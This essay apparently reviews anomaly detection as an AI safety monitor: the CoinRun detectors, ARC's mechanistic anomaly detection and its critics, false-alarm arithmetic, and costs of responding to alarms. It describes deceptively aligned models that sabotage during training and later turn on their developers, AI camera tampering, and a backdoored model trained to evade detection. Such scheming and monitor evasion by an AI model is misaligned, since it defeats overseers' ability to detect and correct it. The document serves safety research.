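Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent hand over single moves to a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. The first detectors triggered a handover when the agent's choice of move was uncertain. This happened mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and seldom when the coin came into view. The team then tried Deep SVDD, a standard method that learns a compact region around the training observations and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. It did about as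 well as handing over at random moments, whether applied to the agent's internal activations or to the raw images.

To find out what an ideal detector could do, the researchers trained two more detectors on the changed levels. The one given raw images called for help in 11.4 percent of time steps with the coin visible and in none without it. The one given only the agent's activations called for help less often with the coin visible (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent), and mostly near ledges. The activations seem to contain no representation of the coin, and a detector that reads only a model's internal state can't react to something the model doesn't represent.

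Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports later experiments in which the helper kept control for the rest of the level. The sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and one based on an ensemble, again failed to beat random requests for help. The two best methods were asking at random, with the same small probability at every step, and asking when the agent's most probable move wasn't probable enough.

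The heuristic works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level. An agent with a 1 percent chance of asking for help at each step has a 39 percent chance of asking if it finishes in 50 steps, and an 87 percent chance of having asked if it is still running after 200. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no damage in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were harmful, help would often come too late.

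### Whether a "usual reason" can separate safe from harmful

The CoinRun agent runs past the coin for the same reason it ran to the right in training, so there may be no unfamiliar mechanism to detect. The refund component that relied on order numbers would likewise look normal to a detector fitted before the website's redesign.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, makes a similar argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* about scheming models. He points out that a deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and later turns on its developers for the same reason, which is to gain power. The model may also have committed small acts of sabotage during training, which would make the later attack less different from the trusted data.

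ARC originally hoped that a detector could distinguish the model's behaviour in training from its behaviour after the turn, even though both involve the same parts of the model. In training, the model's answers differ from case to case because its beliefs about the world differ, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After the turn, its answers differ because its strategy has changed. The disagreement is therefore about whether to describe the model's reason narrowly, as answering honestly, which covers only the training behaviour, or broadly, as doing what served its goals, which covers both.

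Matolcsi's other objection is that, with a narrow description, the detector will flag harmless novelty. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the trusted data, and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but through an unprecedented chain of events. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would separate this case from camera tampering. He suspects that even a new type of drill would set off false alarms. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, but he notes that the question is hard to settle while nobody has a working algorithm.

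Results from existing detectors give his worry some support. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their method also detects images from outside the training categories, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for similar images and 0.90 for very different ones. They present this as a strength, which it is for a developer who wants to know about everything new, but someone looking only for harmful mechanisms would count many of these detections as false alarms.

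ARC's proposed reply relies on camera tampering being fragile. Suppose the AI tampers with two cameras. If we delete the half of its plan that concerns the second camera, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI instead protects the diamond honestly, deleting half of its plan may let the robber succeed, but both cameras will still agree. ARC proposes to predict what the cameras would show with different parts of the plan removed and to treat contradictory pictures as evidence of tampering, a test the robot swarm would pass.

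Matolcsi finds the idea clever but has four doubts:

- Nobody knows how to delete part of a plan in a principled way, or how this relates to ARC's work on explanations.
- The number of possible deletions grows exponentially. A plan with 20 parts already has about a million subsets. He expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Half of that plan could simply fail, which leaves no contradiction.
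- The robber might tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI that defends both cameras would then look guilty, because deleting half of its defence leaves one camera exposed.

ARC acknowledges that the last is a weak spot and has no solution for it. The reply also doesn't address cases where a scheming model's behavior no longer depends on what the cameras show.

ARC often avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by working on a simpler problem. It assumes the developer has a slow, trustworthy model and wants to replace it with a fast one. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's, and the detector has to find such cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks even this may be hopeless. A slow program can choose chess moves by searching every continuation, and a fast network can often find the same moves. But he can't imagine detecting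 a deliberately bad move by matching the network's activations to steps of that search.

An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it." He can't describe how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar activations are, and functional attribution measures how uncorrelated losses are. Both methods are well defined, but no theorem connects either measurement to a change in the reason for an output.

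### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Suppose the refund model handles 10 million calls a day, ten of which involve a harmful mechanism. A detector catches 90 percent of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. Each day it produces 9 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only one alarm in about 11,000 is real.

This is already a very good detector. Its AUROC is about 0.995 if the scores of harmful and harmless calls follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, the average Mallen and colleagues reported for their best probes, would catch only half of the harmful calls at the same false-alarm rate.

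Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of alarm. To get down to nine false alarms a day, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.1 million. At that threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 0.995 would catch 12 percent of harmful calls, or about one a day.

A harmless shift can cause many more false alarms. If new customers raise the average score by about one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the company gets a million false alarms a day. It could raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 1 percent, but the detector would then catch only 59 percent of harmful calls unless their scores had risen too. Mallen and colleagues foresaw this problem for detectors that developers fit on easy questions and then use on hard ones, which should also count as normal.

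A second detector can check the first one's alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based monitor, which needs little compute, on every input and using their own method, functional attribution, only on the inputs it flags. Functional attribution took about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, checking all 10 million daily calls would keep about 3,000 processors busy around the clock, while checking 100,000 alarms would take about 30. After the harmless shift, there would be ten times as many alarms, and checking them would take about 300 processors.

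If the second detector also catches 90 percent of harmful calls and has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, the company is left with about 8 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 125 is real. Independence is a strong assumption, because an unusual but harmless call may well set off both detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave measuring the overlap to future work. The second detector also can't recover harmful calls that the first one missed.

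### Choosing a response to an alarm

The company can block a flagged refund, ask a person to decide, or fall back on a simpler system, here a fixed program that grants a refund only if the record shows a completed check. Suppose wrongly blocking a refund costs $5 in lost goodwill, a person costs $1 for two minutes' work, and using the fixed program unnecessarily costs 10 cents. If each response prevents the harm in all 9 harmful calls that the detector catches, it pays for itself only when the average harm exceeds the amount in the table.

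| Response | Cost per false alarm | Break-even harm at 100,000 false alarms | Break-even harm at a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the refund | $5 | $56,000 | $560,000 |
| Ask a person | $1 | $11,000 | $110,000 |
| Use the fixed program | $0.10 | $1,100 | $11,000 |

The fixed program is the best choice here because its mistakes do little harm and it can't grant an unchecked refund. Many tasks have no such fallback. ARC notes that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes settings.

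If a person spends two minutes checking each alarm, 100,000 alarms take more than 400 people working an eight-hour shift each, and a million take more than 4,000. The person must also be able to recognize the problem. A guard who answers a vault alarm by looking at the camera picture will see a diamond even if it is gone. The guard has to go into the vault, just as the refund agent has to look up the order instead of only reading the model's reply.

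Plaut studies agents that decide when to stop or ask for help. In one experiment, he and his colleagues told 12 language models when to quit a risky task. Across 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. They did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, and he intends his approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent after release.

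He and his colleagues have also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even where mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes the agent can measure exactly how similar each new situation is to earlier ones, which the CoinRun detectors were far from able to do.

ARC suggests shutting the system down after a true alarm and retraining it on the flagged case. Retraining works only if someone can establish what the model should have done. The company should also keep the detector's score out of the training signal, because when Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model to evade detection, its backdoor still worked every time.
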